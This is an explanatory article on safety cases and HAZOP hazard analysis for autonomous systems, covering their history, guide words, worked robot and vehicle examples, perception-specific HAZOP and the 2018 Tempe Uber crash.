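# Safety cases and HAZOP for autonomous systems

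## What a safety case and a HAZOP are

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured examination of a design, in which a team looks for hazards by considering how each part of a system could depart from what its designers intended. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a stated context. Chemical engineers devised HAZOP in the 1960s for large process plants. Safety cases developed under British regulation of nuclear power, chemical works and offshore oil. Engineers now apply both methods to driverless vehicles and robots, whose behaviour comes partly from training on data, although neither method was originally designed for such behaviour.

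### The terms, in one example

Suppose a driverless shuttle carries patients between hospital buildings. The shuttle is an autonomous system, which is a machine or software system that chooses its own actions for some period without a person directing each one. One program detects people and cars in camera images, and other software chooses the shuttle's speed and path. The detection program is a learned component, which means that its behaviour comes from training on data, in this case many labelled images, and not from written rules.

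The shuttle's operating domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, for example on the hospital's own roads, in daylight, at up to 20 km/h. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard is the shuttle moving towards a person it has not detected, but the person may still step aside and avoid an accident. A cause is whatever brings about the hazard, which here might be low sun shining into the camera or training images that included too few people in wheelchairs. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same missed detection carries less risk at walking pace than at full speed.

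London's Docklands Light Railway has long run driverless trains, but physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. According to McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) in *The Safety of Autonomy*, newer autonomous systems work in surroundings that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and they pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. For example, someone driving from York to London fills in many details that no instruction mentioned. An autonomous vehicle has to fill them in without a human's understanding of the world. Hazards also depend on the surroundings. McDermid and colleagues point out that the same humanoid robot poses different hazards in a retirement home and in a factory.

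### Finding hazards and arguing about them

A HAZOP team looks for what could go wrong, and the writers of a safety case argue that the system's design and operation deal with it well enough. For the shuttle, a HAZOP team might note that the detector could report a person too late, name low sun as a cause, and recommend a lower speed at certain hours. The safety case writers would then have to argue that the remaining risk from late detection is acceptable, using the HAZOP team's record and braking tests at the lower speed as evidence.

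The standard short account of a safety case comes from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) says a safety case should explain clearly, fully and defensibly why a system is "acceptably safe to operate in a particular context". Absolute safety is unobtainable, so the writers have to measure the system against some notion of tolerable risk. They also have to specify the context, because almost anything is unsafe in the wrong use, including Kelly's example of an ordinary house brick.

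Kelly divides a safety case into requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them. In the cases he had reviewed, the argument was often neglected. Developers would supply hundreds of pages of fault trees or failure tables without explaining how these related to the safety objectives. The same can happen with a HAZOP record, which is evidence of a search for hazards but does not explain why the system is safe enough. Kelly remarks that a company does not have a safety case if its document called the Safety Case contains no compelling argument.

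A safety case needs a hazard analysis, and a HAZOP is one way to produce it. *Safety and Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Bishop, 2010) lists HAZOP with fault trees and failure mode analysis among the techniques that can go into a nuclear safety case. A developer can choose a different hazard analysis, and can also carry out a HAZOP just to improve the design in an industry where nobody asks for a safety case.

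### HAZOP: from a phenol plant to an international standard

HAZOP came out of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company, when the company was building much larger plants and having trouble making them run. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, mentions a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that its owner abandoned within six months of the first start-up.

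Histories of HAZOP may give its date of origin as 1963, 1964 or 1968, depending on whether they count the first idea or the finished procedure. Crawley traces the idea to 1964, when ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division applied Method Study, a way of questioning each step of a piece of work, to the design of a new phenol plant. Other histories date the phenol study to 1963. According to Crawley, the complete method had its first trial in 1968 on a boiler plant, under Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell.

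According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP*, the first published description of the method was a 1974 paper by Lawley, one of the ICI engineers who developed it. Guides followed in 1976, 1977 (from the Chemical Industries Association) and 1981. The international standard, IEC 61882, appeared in 2001, and a second edition replaced it in 2016. In 1974, the same year as Lawley's paper, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people after a badly executed change to the plant. According to Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies*, the chemical industry at large began to take up the technique only after Flixborough.

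ICI's engineers originally intended HAZOP for examining the steady running of a large continuous plant, where material flows through pipes and vessels at set rates, temperatures and pressures. Users had to adapt the method for other kinds of system, and they did not always do so. Crawley says that in the 1980s teams tended to study batch processes as though they were continuous. A batch process is a sequence of separate actions, each of which needs its own prompts, and teams that ignored this difference missed possible outcomes. Drilling for oil combines steady operation with many batch steps, and the drilling version of HAZOP took some time to develop.

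A HAZOP could be worth the effort. In 1984 a drilling HAZOP for the Clyde platform in the North Sea considered a degasser, a simple vessel that removes gas from returning drilling mud and that companies often buy off the shelf. The team found that a large inflow of gas could blow out the vessel's liquid seal, so the designers deepened the seal. On the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010, an inflow of hydrocarbons did blow out the seal of such a vessel and released gas into the drilling area. Crawley believes that the changes made on Clyde could have reduced the damage there. That is one expert's judgement about one accident, but the example is typical of the problems HAZOP was developed to handle, because the vessel had a known function and engineers could calculate how more gas than expected would affect it.

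### Safety cases: from licensing to structured argument

The safety case is older than the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, where many accounts begin its history. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) traces it to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. British nuclear plants need a licence under an Act of 1965, and Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) notes that a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case. The chemical industry followed in 1984, when regulations required British manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances to prepare safety cases. These regulations came after Flixborough and the 1976 release of toxic substances at Seveso in Italy.

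Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, explained the reasoning in his lecture *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) by comparing the 1984 regulations with an earlier reform. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later a new law addressed that specific danger by requiring at least two outlets from every seam. The 1984 regulations instead required the manufacturer to demonstrate that it had identified its major hazards and provided adequate controls. Cullen observed that major accidents often come from several factors coinciding and that history is unlikely to repeat itself exactly, so a rule written in response to one accident may do little to prevent another.

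The fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Cullen's report on the fire came out in November 1990 (Woolfson, 1993, *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*). The first of its 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, dates the resulting regulations to November 1992 and their entry into force to 31 May 1993. Under the 1984 regulations for chemical works, the regulator could demand improvements but did not formally approve the safety case. The offshore regulations went further by requiring the regulator to accept the case before the activity could lawfully go ahead. An operator that then departed from the procedures in its own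 safety case could be prosecuted. Similar provisions for the railways followed in 1994.

Bloomfield and Bishop identify the 1997 revision of Def Stan 00-55, a Ministry of Defence standard, as the first standard to explicitly require a software safety case. Their own consultancy, Adelard, drafted those requirements and in 1998 published a manual that set out safety cases as claims, arguments and evidence (CAE). In the same year Kelly completed a York doctoral thesis describing the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), though some later papers date it to 1999. GSN presents a safety argument as a diagram, in which the writer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Both notations draw heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 analysis of how people justify claims in ordinary reasoning. Kelly's 2003 list of GSN users already included Eurofighter avionics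 and the extension of London's Jubilee line. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the third version of the notation's standard.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases have made anything safer, even after many years of use. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, argued that the main benefit came from preparing the case. He gave the example of an operator that, while writing one, noticed long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves and spent some £6 million on changes. He also conceded that inspectors had found safety cases that made poor installations look good, and others that made good installations look worse than they were. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, consider the evidence for their value poor. It consists mostly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts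 of successful projects. Nobody has shown that spending money on a safety case improves safety more than spending the same amount on, for instance, following a detailed technical standard. They add, fairly, that most other safety activities lack such proof too.

Developers of autonomous systems have a more practical reason to use safety cases. As Bloomfield and Bishop note, detailed rules are based on past experience, and they suit an industry badly when its technology is changing fast. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) found that autonomous systems had too few validated standards for developers to rely on compliance alone. Developers therefore have to argue from the behaviour of the system itself.

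### Why learned behaviour troubles both

To recognise a deviation, a HAZOP team must know the design intent, which is what a part of the system is meant to do. For a pipe in a phenol plant, the drawings and design data supply it. For the hospital shuttle's detector, someone might write "detect every person near the road", but that doesn't settle whether the detector must report a person when only a shoe shows behind a parked van, or whether it should ignore a life-size figure on a poster. Engineers can answer some of these questions in writing, but the detector's behaviour comes from its training images, not from what they write. With machine learning, as McDermid and colleagues put it, "the objectives are not directly defined".

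Engineers can specify the detector's role in the shuttle, for example that it must report a person early enough for the shuttle to brake, but they have no complete written account of which images should lead to which reports. A HAZOP can therefore still examine what would happen if the detector failed in its role, but it is much less effective at finding the conditions under which the detector will fail.

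The writers of a safety case face the same gap with evidence, because they need test results that carry over to use. An engineer who has tested a steel vessel at high pressure has good physical reasons to trust an identical vessel at a lower one. Few such reasons exist for a trained model. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the problem with pointwise robustness, a property that researchers try to prove mathematically. Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input such as a camera image, and η a set of inputs close to *x*. The classifier is robust at *x* if *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x*) for every *y* in η, so no small change to the image alters the answer.

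Such a proof covers the neighbourhood of one image. The choice of neighbourhood is arbitrary, and the usual mathematical measures of closeness correspond poorly to what people see as similar. A more serious problem for a safety case is that nobody can list in advance all the images the shuttle will encounter. A developer might prove robustness around ten thousand summer photographs and learn little about how the model performs in November, when people wear dark coats and carry umbrellas. A difference between the data used in training or testing and the data encountered in use is called distribution shift. Other verification techniques aim at more general behaviour, but they need a functional specification to check the model against, and that specification is missing for perception. Bloomfield and colleagues do not expect trial driving alone to fill the gap either.

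McDermid and colleagues argue that autonomy requires adding to established safety engineering rather than replacing it. Their approach includes a modified HAZOP for the parts of a system that sense and interpret its surroundings. This HAZOP covers the limits of sensors and the characteristics of trained models, and its results help set the safety requirements that the safety case must address. A separate analysis looks for decisions that would be dangerous even if the system understood its surroundings perfectly. Autonomous systems can also have ordinary software faults. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran conventional code analysis on YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, they found memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible values into its network.

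## How a HAZOP examines an autonomous system

A HAZOP has four stages: definition, preparation, examination, and documentation with follow-up. BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), the British printing of the first edition of IEC 61882, describes them most fully. The current edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), keeps the four stages. Its main changes were clearer terms and a better case study.

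### Setting up the study

A project manager starts the study, appoints a study leader and agrees the scope with them. For a delivery robot, the scope might include the robot and its remote operators but leave out the warehouse that loads it. The manager and the leader also decide whether the team should only identify problems or also suggest remedies.

BSI recommends a HAZOP team of at least four people and rarely more than seven, because larger teams work more slowly. The leader should have experience of running HAZOPs and no close connection with the design. The team also needs a recorder, a designer who can explain how the system would respond to a deviation, and a user who knows the conditions in which the system will work. Specialists and maintenance staff join when needed. For a robot with a learned detector, one specialist might be the engineer who trained the detector.

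The best time for a HAZOP is just before the designers freeze the design. Much earlier, the design lacks the detail needed to answer the team's questions. The team works from a model of the system, which for a chemical plant is usually a piping diagram. For a robot, it might be a set of diagrams showing how data flow, how the robot changes modes, and when each signal should arrive. The leader must have any errors in these documents corrected before the sessions begin.

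### Nodes, parameters and guide words

Someone familiar with the design divides the model into nodes, each small enough for the team to state its design intent. Complex or dangerous systems need smaller nodes, while larger nodes save time on simpler, safer systems. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses operational functions as nodes and includes the flows of data and commands between them in the model. A delivery robot's nodes could include its camera detector, route planner and motor controller.

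Each node has parameters, such as the temperature of a liquid or the timing of a message. These terms vary between documents. As Primatech's *comparison of hazop application guide* (2017) explains, the 2001 standard replaced "node" with "part" and "parameter" with "element" or "characteristic" to suit industries outside chemical processing. The 2016 edition calls parameters "properties".

The team combines each parameter with guide words. The standard has seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. The last column of the table below shows how BSI interprets them for programmable electronics, where the team examines signals instead of fluids.

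| Guide word | General meaning | Reading for a data or control signal |
|---|---|---|
| No, not | Complete negation of the design intent | No signal passes |
| More | Quantitative increase | Data pass at a higher rate than intended |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Data pass at a lower rate than intended |
| As well as | Qualitative increase: something extra happens | An additional or spurious signal is present |
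| Part of | Qualitative decrease: only some of the intent happens | The signal is incomplete |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | "Normally not relevant" |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The signal is incorrect |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The signal arrives too early |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The signal arrives too late |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | The signal arrives ahead of its place in the sequence |
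| After | Too late in a sequence | The signal arrives behind its place in the sequence |

A team may add its own guide words, but only before the examination starts. BSI advises care in choosing them, since a very specific word can limit the discussion and a very general one can leave it unfocused.

### The examination

The leader picks a node, and the team agrees on its design intent. The leader then chooses a parameter and a guide word, and the team asks whether together they describe a credible deviation. If they do, the team works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. It also notes any safeguards, meaning features that would prevent, detect or limit the problem. The team still discusses and records a hazard that already has a safeguard. It then agrees on any action, and the recorder writes down who is responsible for it.

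The leader repeats this for the other guide words, then the other parameters, and finally the other nodes. A team can also apply one guide word to all the parameters of a node before moving to the next word. In principle, both orders produce the same results.

Some teams record every combination, while others record only those that revealed a problem. The shorter record is easier to manage, but an auditor cannot tell from it how thorough the study was. After the sessions, the project manager must ensure that people carry out the actions. If these change the design significantly, the manager should consider reconvening the team, because a remedy can introduce a new hazard.

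### A worked example: the speed command of a delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels along pavements. The node is the link through which its planner sends commands to its motor controller, and the parameter is the commanded speed. The design intent is that the planner sends a forward speed between 0 and 1.5 m/s ten times a second, and the controller applies it immediately. In the situation under study, the robot is travelling along a busy pavement and must stop if a pedestrian steps in front of it.

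| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No speed command reaches the controller | The planner crashes or a connector works loose | The controller keeps the last speed and the robot hits the pedestrian | A bumper switch cuts motor power, but only after contact | Make the controller brake after 0.3 s without a command (controls engineer) |
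| More | The command is higher than intended | After an update, the planner sends km/h where the controller expects m/s | The robot reaches its mechanical limit of 3 m/s and needs four times the braking distance | A speed cap in the planner, which does not catch a mistake in units | Add a 1.5 m/s cap in the controller (controls engineer) |
| Late | The stop command arrives 0.5 s late | Many people in view overload the processor | The robot travels 0.75 m further before it brakes | The planner allows a spare 0.5 m, which is too little | Time-stamp commands and brake if one is over 0.2 s old; measure delays under full load (software engineer) |
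| Reverse | The command has the wrong sign | Two programs use different sign conventions | The robot backs into someone behind it, where it has no sensor | None | Make the controller reject negative speeds (controls engineer) |

The action for "no" would not fix the problem under "late", because commands that are each half a second old can still arrive ten times a second, leaving no gap for the controller to detect. The "reverse" row is also worth including, even though BSI describes that word as normally irrelevant to programmable electronics, because a speed has an obvious opposite, unlike a signal travelling along a wire.

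The result also depends on the situation. Braking when commands stop is sensible on a pavement, but on a road crossing it could leave the robot stopped in front of a lorry. The team would have to examine the guide word "no" again for crossings and perhaps choose a different response.

### How large the task becomes

If *n* is the number of nodes, *p* the average number of parameters per node, *g* the number of guide words and *s* the number of situations, the number of combinations to consider is

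*N* = *n* × *p* × *g* × *s*.

Suppose the delivery robot has 12 nodes with 4 parameters each, and the team applies all 11 guide words in 6 situations. Then *N* = 12 × 4 × 11 × 6 = 3,168 combinations. At five minutes per combination, the team would need 264 hours, or 88 three-hour sessions.

Teams rarely examine every combination. According to IEC, the leader generally chooses the applicable pairs of guide word and parameter in advance, since many pairs don't describe a credible deviation. If the leader keeps an average of 5 guide words per parameter and the team finds that two situations cover the important differences, the total falls to 480 combinations, which take 40 hours to examine. This saving depends on the leader's judgement before the discussion begins. A leader who followed BSI's table literally would have removed "reverse" from the robot's worksheet.

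Another way to reduce the work is to consider situations only when rating hazards, not when searching for them. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) did this for driverless vehicles in a depot. The analysts applied only four prompts to each functional requirement: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They identified eight hazards, then assessed the risk at speeds below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph, with and without restrictions on people entering the area. Eight hazards under four sets of conditions need at most 32 ratings. However, a team working this way may miss a hazard that arises only in one particular situation.

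### From pipes to software and robots

Engineers often call a HAZOP of a computer control system a CHAZOP, for computer or control HAZOP. The team follows signals between sensors, controllers and valves, much as earlier teams followed liquid through pipes. In *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, Pumfrey (1999) developed a variant for software called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). Its guide words describe failures in the flow of information, in which a message is missing, is sent when it should not be, arrives early or late, or carries a wrong value. Pumfrey revised the guide words and working practices through case studies and industrial trials.

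A robot that works beside people also needs an analysis of what those people do. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes a method that takes its parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a notation software engineers already use early in a project. This helps because ordinary HAZOP offers little guidance on choosing parameters, although the whole study depends on them.

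A use case is a task that the system performs for someone, together with the conditions that should hold before, during and after it. One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps elderly patients stand up, sit down and walk. Before it helps someone stand, the robot should be in front of the patient. Applying the guide word "no" to this condition gives a deviation in which the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. Guiochet applies six guide words to each of the standing-up task's nine conditions, which makes 54 possible deviations.

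A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages that pass between the people and the robot. A message can be physical, such as a patient's push on the handles. For each message, the analyst considers its order, timing, sender and receiver, any condition attached to it, and the values it carries. Here the guide word "reverse" can mean that two messages come in the wrong order, and "more" can mean that a force or another value is too high.

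Guiochet reports on three European research projects that used the method. PHRIENDS and SAPHARI involved mobile robots with arms in workplaces shared with people, and MIRAS involved the walker. The deviation figures below combine those from use cases and messages.

| | PHRIENDS | MIRAS | SAPHARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case conditions | 39 | 45 | 54 |
| Messages | 91 | 52 | 122 |
| Deviations considered | 1,694 | 993 | 2,520 |
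| Deviations with a meaningful interpretation | 768 | 297 | 152 |
| Interpreted deviations with a recommendation | 394 | 157 | 86 |
| Hazards | 21 | 16 | 28 |

In each project, robot engineers and other experts checked the diagrams, and then one analyst did most of the work. A second person reviewed the tables, and the experts then validated the lists of hazards and recommendations. Each study took less than half a month of one person's time, so the thousands of combinations were manageable.

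The proportion of deviations that the analysts found meaningful ranged from 45% in PHRIENDS to 6% in SAPHARI, although the two robots did similar work. Each project had a different analyst and different diagrams, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the analyst's judgement. The SAPHARI study still identified more hazards than the PHRIENDS study, which suggests that the number of completed worksheet rows is a poor measure of what a study has found.

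For MIRAS, Guiochet also compared the HAZOP-UML results with those of a preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler early search that a safety analyst and robot experts had carried out in a workshop. The workshop had identified six of the sixteen hazards that HAZOP-UML found. The other ten included the possibility that the robot would get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. Analysing the use cases revealed some hazards that analysing the messages did not, and vice versa. A further analysis of 215 deviations in the robot's operating modes found no new hazards but produced additional recommendations. The comparison favours HAZOP-UML, but it covers only one robot, comes from the laboratory that developed the method, and cannot reveal hazards that both methods missed.

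The method covers only hazards from the robot's tasks, so electrocution and similar machine hazards need a separate analysis. Its diagrams and worksheets also have no explicit place for environmental conditions. Guiochet notes that the same scenario may have different deviations and consequences in bright or poor light.

### Driving tasks and the unmanned protective vehicle

Environmental conditions are central to *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues, 2018), a study for a German road-works project. The driverless vehicle was meant to follow a works vehicle along the hard shoulder of a motorway and protect the road workers from crashes. The vehicle was still at the concept stage, so the team had a description of its functions but no detailed technical design.

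Bagschik and colleagues concluded that they could not use HAZOP unchanged, because the standard has no guide words for the specific tasks of an automated vehicle. "Too much flow" clearly describes a faulty valve, but no standard guide word points as directly to a planner that ignores the one relevant object or chooses a turn the vehicle cannot physically make. "Other than" could cover both, but it is too broad to help the team much in thinking of them. The standard lets teams add guide words, so the problem is more with the list than the procedure.

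The researchers first drew a skill graph, which breaks the vehicle's overall task into the activities it depends on. For example, following a lane depends on perceiving the lane and controlling the vehicle's motion. They then wrote separate keywords for each kind of skill, such as "nonexistent" and "too large" for perception, "conflicting" and "physically not possible" for planning, and "absent" and "wrong" for action. They identified 37 malfunctions from 16 functions.

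A malfunction is dangerous only in some surroundings, so the researchers used a database to combine each malfunction with a set of scenes. Each scene specified details such as the road markings, the weather, the vehicle's speed, and whether a person or object was on the hard shoulder. To limit the number of scenes, the researchers gave most details only two or three values. For example, the weather was either within the vehicle's design limits or outside them.

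This produced 5,328 events for each of the vehicle's four operating modes, or 21,312 in all. The paper reports 145 scenes, but 5,328 is 37 × 144. Filtering rules then removed events that could not occur or made no sense, such as a failure to recognise an object on an empty hard shoulder. In each of the three automated modes, the rules removed 2,664 events in which the vehicle was travelling at 80 km/h, because its automated speed limit was 10 km/h. This left 1,462 relevant events, and a team of experts judged 750 of them hazardous.

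In one of these, the vehicle is following at 10 km/h, a person or animal is on the hard shoulder, and the software fails to treat them as relevant. The vehicle doesn't stop and injures them.

The database made the search systematic, but the researchers offer no proof that it was complete and knew of no way to measure completeness. They had not yet compared its results with a list that experts had drawn up independently. Many events also led to the same hazard. Grouping similar scenes would reduce this repetition, but it is hard to prove that the grouping omits nothing dangerous. This vehicle had a very restricted task, and the researchers expected many more events for a vehicle in city traffic.

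### Limits that do not come from learning

A HAZOP can be weak even when every part of the system follows written rules. Its success depends heavily on the leader's skill and the team's knowledge, and experiments have begun to measure how much results vary between teams. The team also examines only what the model includes. If the delivery robot's diagrams leave out the remote operator who can take control, the worksheet will have no row for two people sending commands at once.

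HAZOP mostly considers one deviation at a time. Suppose the robot's stop command arrives 0.25 s late, which adds about 0.38 m to its stopping distance, and wet leaves add another 0.3 m. The planner's spare half metre would cover either deviation but not both. Checking every pair is rarely practical. The 12 nodes, 4 parameters and 11 guide words used earlier give 528 single deviations, which form 139,128 pairs even before the team considers different situations. Bagschik and colleagues excluded events with more than one malfunction, in line with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and noted that including them would significantly increase the number of relevant events. When a team needs to study several deviations together, BSI suggests using a fault tree, a diagram of how combinations of failures can lead to one unwanted event.

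A fault tree can also help estimate how likely a failure is, which a HAZOP worksheet alone cannot do. Some teams add a rough risk ranking to each row, but they have to get the figures for it from elsewhere. For robots that work with people, Guiochet found that risk information is usually too complex or impossible to obtain at this stage.

HAZOP's most basic limit is its assumption that a problem can arise only when something departs from the design intent. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* states this assumption directly. A delivery robot might keep exactly to its planned speed and path and still force a wheelchair user off a narrow pavement, because the intent itself is at fault. The IEC asks designers to identify foreseeable misuse and teams to consider abnormal conditions such as extreme weather, but it observes that most written design intents cover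 only basic functions in normal operation. Bagschik and colleagues partly addressed this limit by including scenes in which the vehicle had no malfunction but was outside the conditions its designers had allowed for.

*EHAZOP* (2024), an ethical hazard analysis of an assistive robot, instead uses the user's expectations as its baseline, so the guide word "late" means later than the user expected. A team using it can notice when a robot follows its specification but still surprises the person it is helping. However, the team has to know what users expect, and a new patient and an experienced nurse may expect quite different things from the same robot. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), another approach, identifies control actions that would be unsafe in a given context, including actions that match the designer's intent.

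## Applying guide words to learned perception

An automated vehicle's perception software turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a world model, a constantly updated description of where the lanes, vehicles and people are and how they are moving. The decision software uses this model to choose the vehicle's path. Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the decision software has nothing else to check the model against, so it has to rely on the model being correct. Even faultless decision software may steer the vehicle into an obstacle that is missing from the model.

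Molloy and McDermid use the term "hazardous internal system state" for a significant difference between the world model and the real world. The word "significant" is necessary because every world model is slightly wrong. Sensors have limited resolution, and their signals take time to arrive and to process. The world model also describes the vehicle itself, so it would be significantly wrong if it listed the brakes as working when they had failed.

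This version of HAZOP starts after engineers have analysed the whole vehicle and listed its hazards, such as leaving the lane. They then look for causes of those hazards in the perception system. The team treats sensing and interpretation together, and examines the information they pass to the decision software.

### A revised set of guide words

SHARD, Pumfrey's variant of HAZOP for software, implicitly assumed that messages were fairly simple, such as a single number. A camera image contains much more, so Molloy and McDermid reconsidered what each of the eleven standard guide words could mean for perception. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in what the world model contains, not the order in which the software identified it. They added "intermittent" because of malfunctions in real vehicles.

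In the table below, the examples for "no", "more", "as well as", "part of" and "other than" come from real systems that Molloy and McDermid describe. The others are illustrations.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No, not | The software misses a relevant element | It misses a pedestrian standing behind another at a crossing |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant | A system that looks for painted taxiway lines also picks out joints in the concrete |
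| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant | It finds three people in a group of five |
| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there | A Tesla's display shows a crossing truck where there is only a cloud |
| Part of | It fails to identify an element that is there | It misses a pedestrian partly hidden by a tree |
| Other than | It classifies an element wrongly | A Tesla classifies the moon as an amber traffic light |
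| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking towards the vehicle appears to be walking away |
| Early | It identifies an object sooner than safety requires, perhaps causing an unnecessary response | The vehicle brakes for someone still far from the road |
| Late | It identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | The vehicle no longer has room to stop |
| Intermittent | An element comes and goes between images, or its classification changes | A cyclist disappears from the world model for half a second |

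Several of these guide words overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all describe false negatives, in which the software misses something present. "More" and "as well as" describe false positives, in which it reports something absent. Molloy and McDermid think experience might justify a shorter list, although "more" and "less" would still be useful for errors in counting.

A deviation on the list is not necessarily dangerous. The truck in the clouds would have vanished as the Tesla drove on, whereas a car that slows for the moon could be hit from behind by a driver who sees no traffic light. The team needs to know the driving situation and the rest of the vehicle's design to tell which deviations are dangerous.

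### Sixty cells for one radar function

Molloy and McDermid tried the guide words on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. They used radar in their example to show that the method also works for sensors other than cameras. The worksheet has four parameters: the relative speed of the vehicle ahead, the distance to it, and the car's own speed and acceleration. They applied "more", "less", "not", "intermittent" and "reverse" to each parameter on motorways, other main roads and urban roads. One function with one sensor therefore needed 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 cells.

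| Parameter and guide word | Effect on the car | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Relative speed, more | It leaves a longer gap | Another vehicle cuts in on a motorway; traffic builds up behind on other roads |
| Distance, more | It accepts a higher speed relative to the vehicle ahead | It gets too close |
| Distance, not | It cannot track the vehicle ahead | Cruise control stops working, with a possible collision |
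| Own speed, less | It leaves a shorter gap | It gets too close |
| Distance, reverse | It speeds up when it should slow down, and the opposite | Erratic driving, with a possible collision |

The first row is a useful result because it shows how other drivers' responses can make a longer gap dangerous, even though a longer gap sounds safe. The last row describes a physical impossibility, since a negative distance would put the other vehicle behind or inside the car. It still leads to a derived safety requirement to detect and reject impossible values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it failed to respond to such values.

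Much of the worksheet is repetitive. The type of road changes the consequence in only 4 of the 20 combinations of parameter and guide word. The causes are also nearly the same in every row: a malfunctioning radar, incorrect interpretation of its data, or a value out of range. Some rows add environmental conditions or a conflict with internal data. Listing "incorrect interpretation of radar data" as a cause does not help an engineer identify which vehicles, road layouts or weather lead to the error.

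Repetition also makes mistakes easy to overlook. In the corresponding table for automatic emergency braking, Molloy and McDermid write that an overstated distance causes early braking and an understated one causes late braking. This is backwards, because an overstated distance makes the car brake as though it had more room than it does. The consequences are correct in the cruise control table.

The cruise control table has no rows for "late", although the guide word is on the list. Suppose the car is closing on a queue at 20 m/s and its distance reading is 0.3 s old. The reading then overstates the distance by 20 × 0.3 = 6 m. The immediate effect is the same as for "distance, more", but recalibrating the radar would not help. The car would need a limit on the age of the data it uses.

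Rows are most useful when physics connects the deviation to the hazard. For a camera that helps keep a car in its lane, Molloy and McDermid consider what happens if it underestimates how sharply the road bends ahead. A car travelling at speed *v* round a bend of radius *r* has a sideways acceleration of

*a* = *v*²/*r*.

If the designers limit sideways acceleration to 3 m/s², the highest speed for a bend with a radius of 100 m is √(3 × 100), or about 17.3 m/s. If the camera reports a radius of 150 m, the calculated maximum rises to about 21.2 m/s, and the actual sideways acceleration at that speed would be 4.5 m/s². Overstating the radius by 50% therefore takes the car 50% over the limit, and engineers can use this relationship to set a maximum error for the camera. They have no comparable formula for how the contents of an image lead to a missed pedestrian.

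Molloy and McDermid expect the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway, and reply that such malfunctions have reached vehicles on the road. They accept that the tables need another column for operating modes, because a wrong relative speed has different effects when a car is moving off from a standstill than when it is holding a steady speed. To limit the work, they suggest that manufacturers share an analysis of common driving functions and extend it for new designs. Aircraft makers already use hazard lists this way. For example, the Airbus A380's steerable landing gear added the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line.

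### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator in the driver's seat was responsible for monitoring the car. Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate the guide words "late" and "intermittent". In their account, the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact, after repeatedly changing her classification.

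The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contradicts part of this account. According to the report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it determined that a collision was imminent. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds that at this point the system had identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path.

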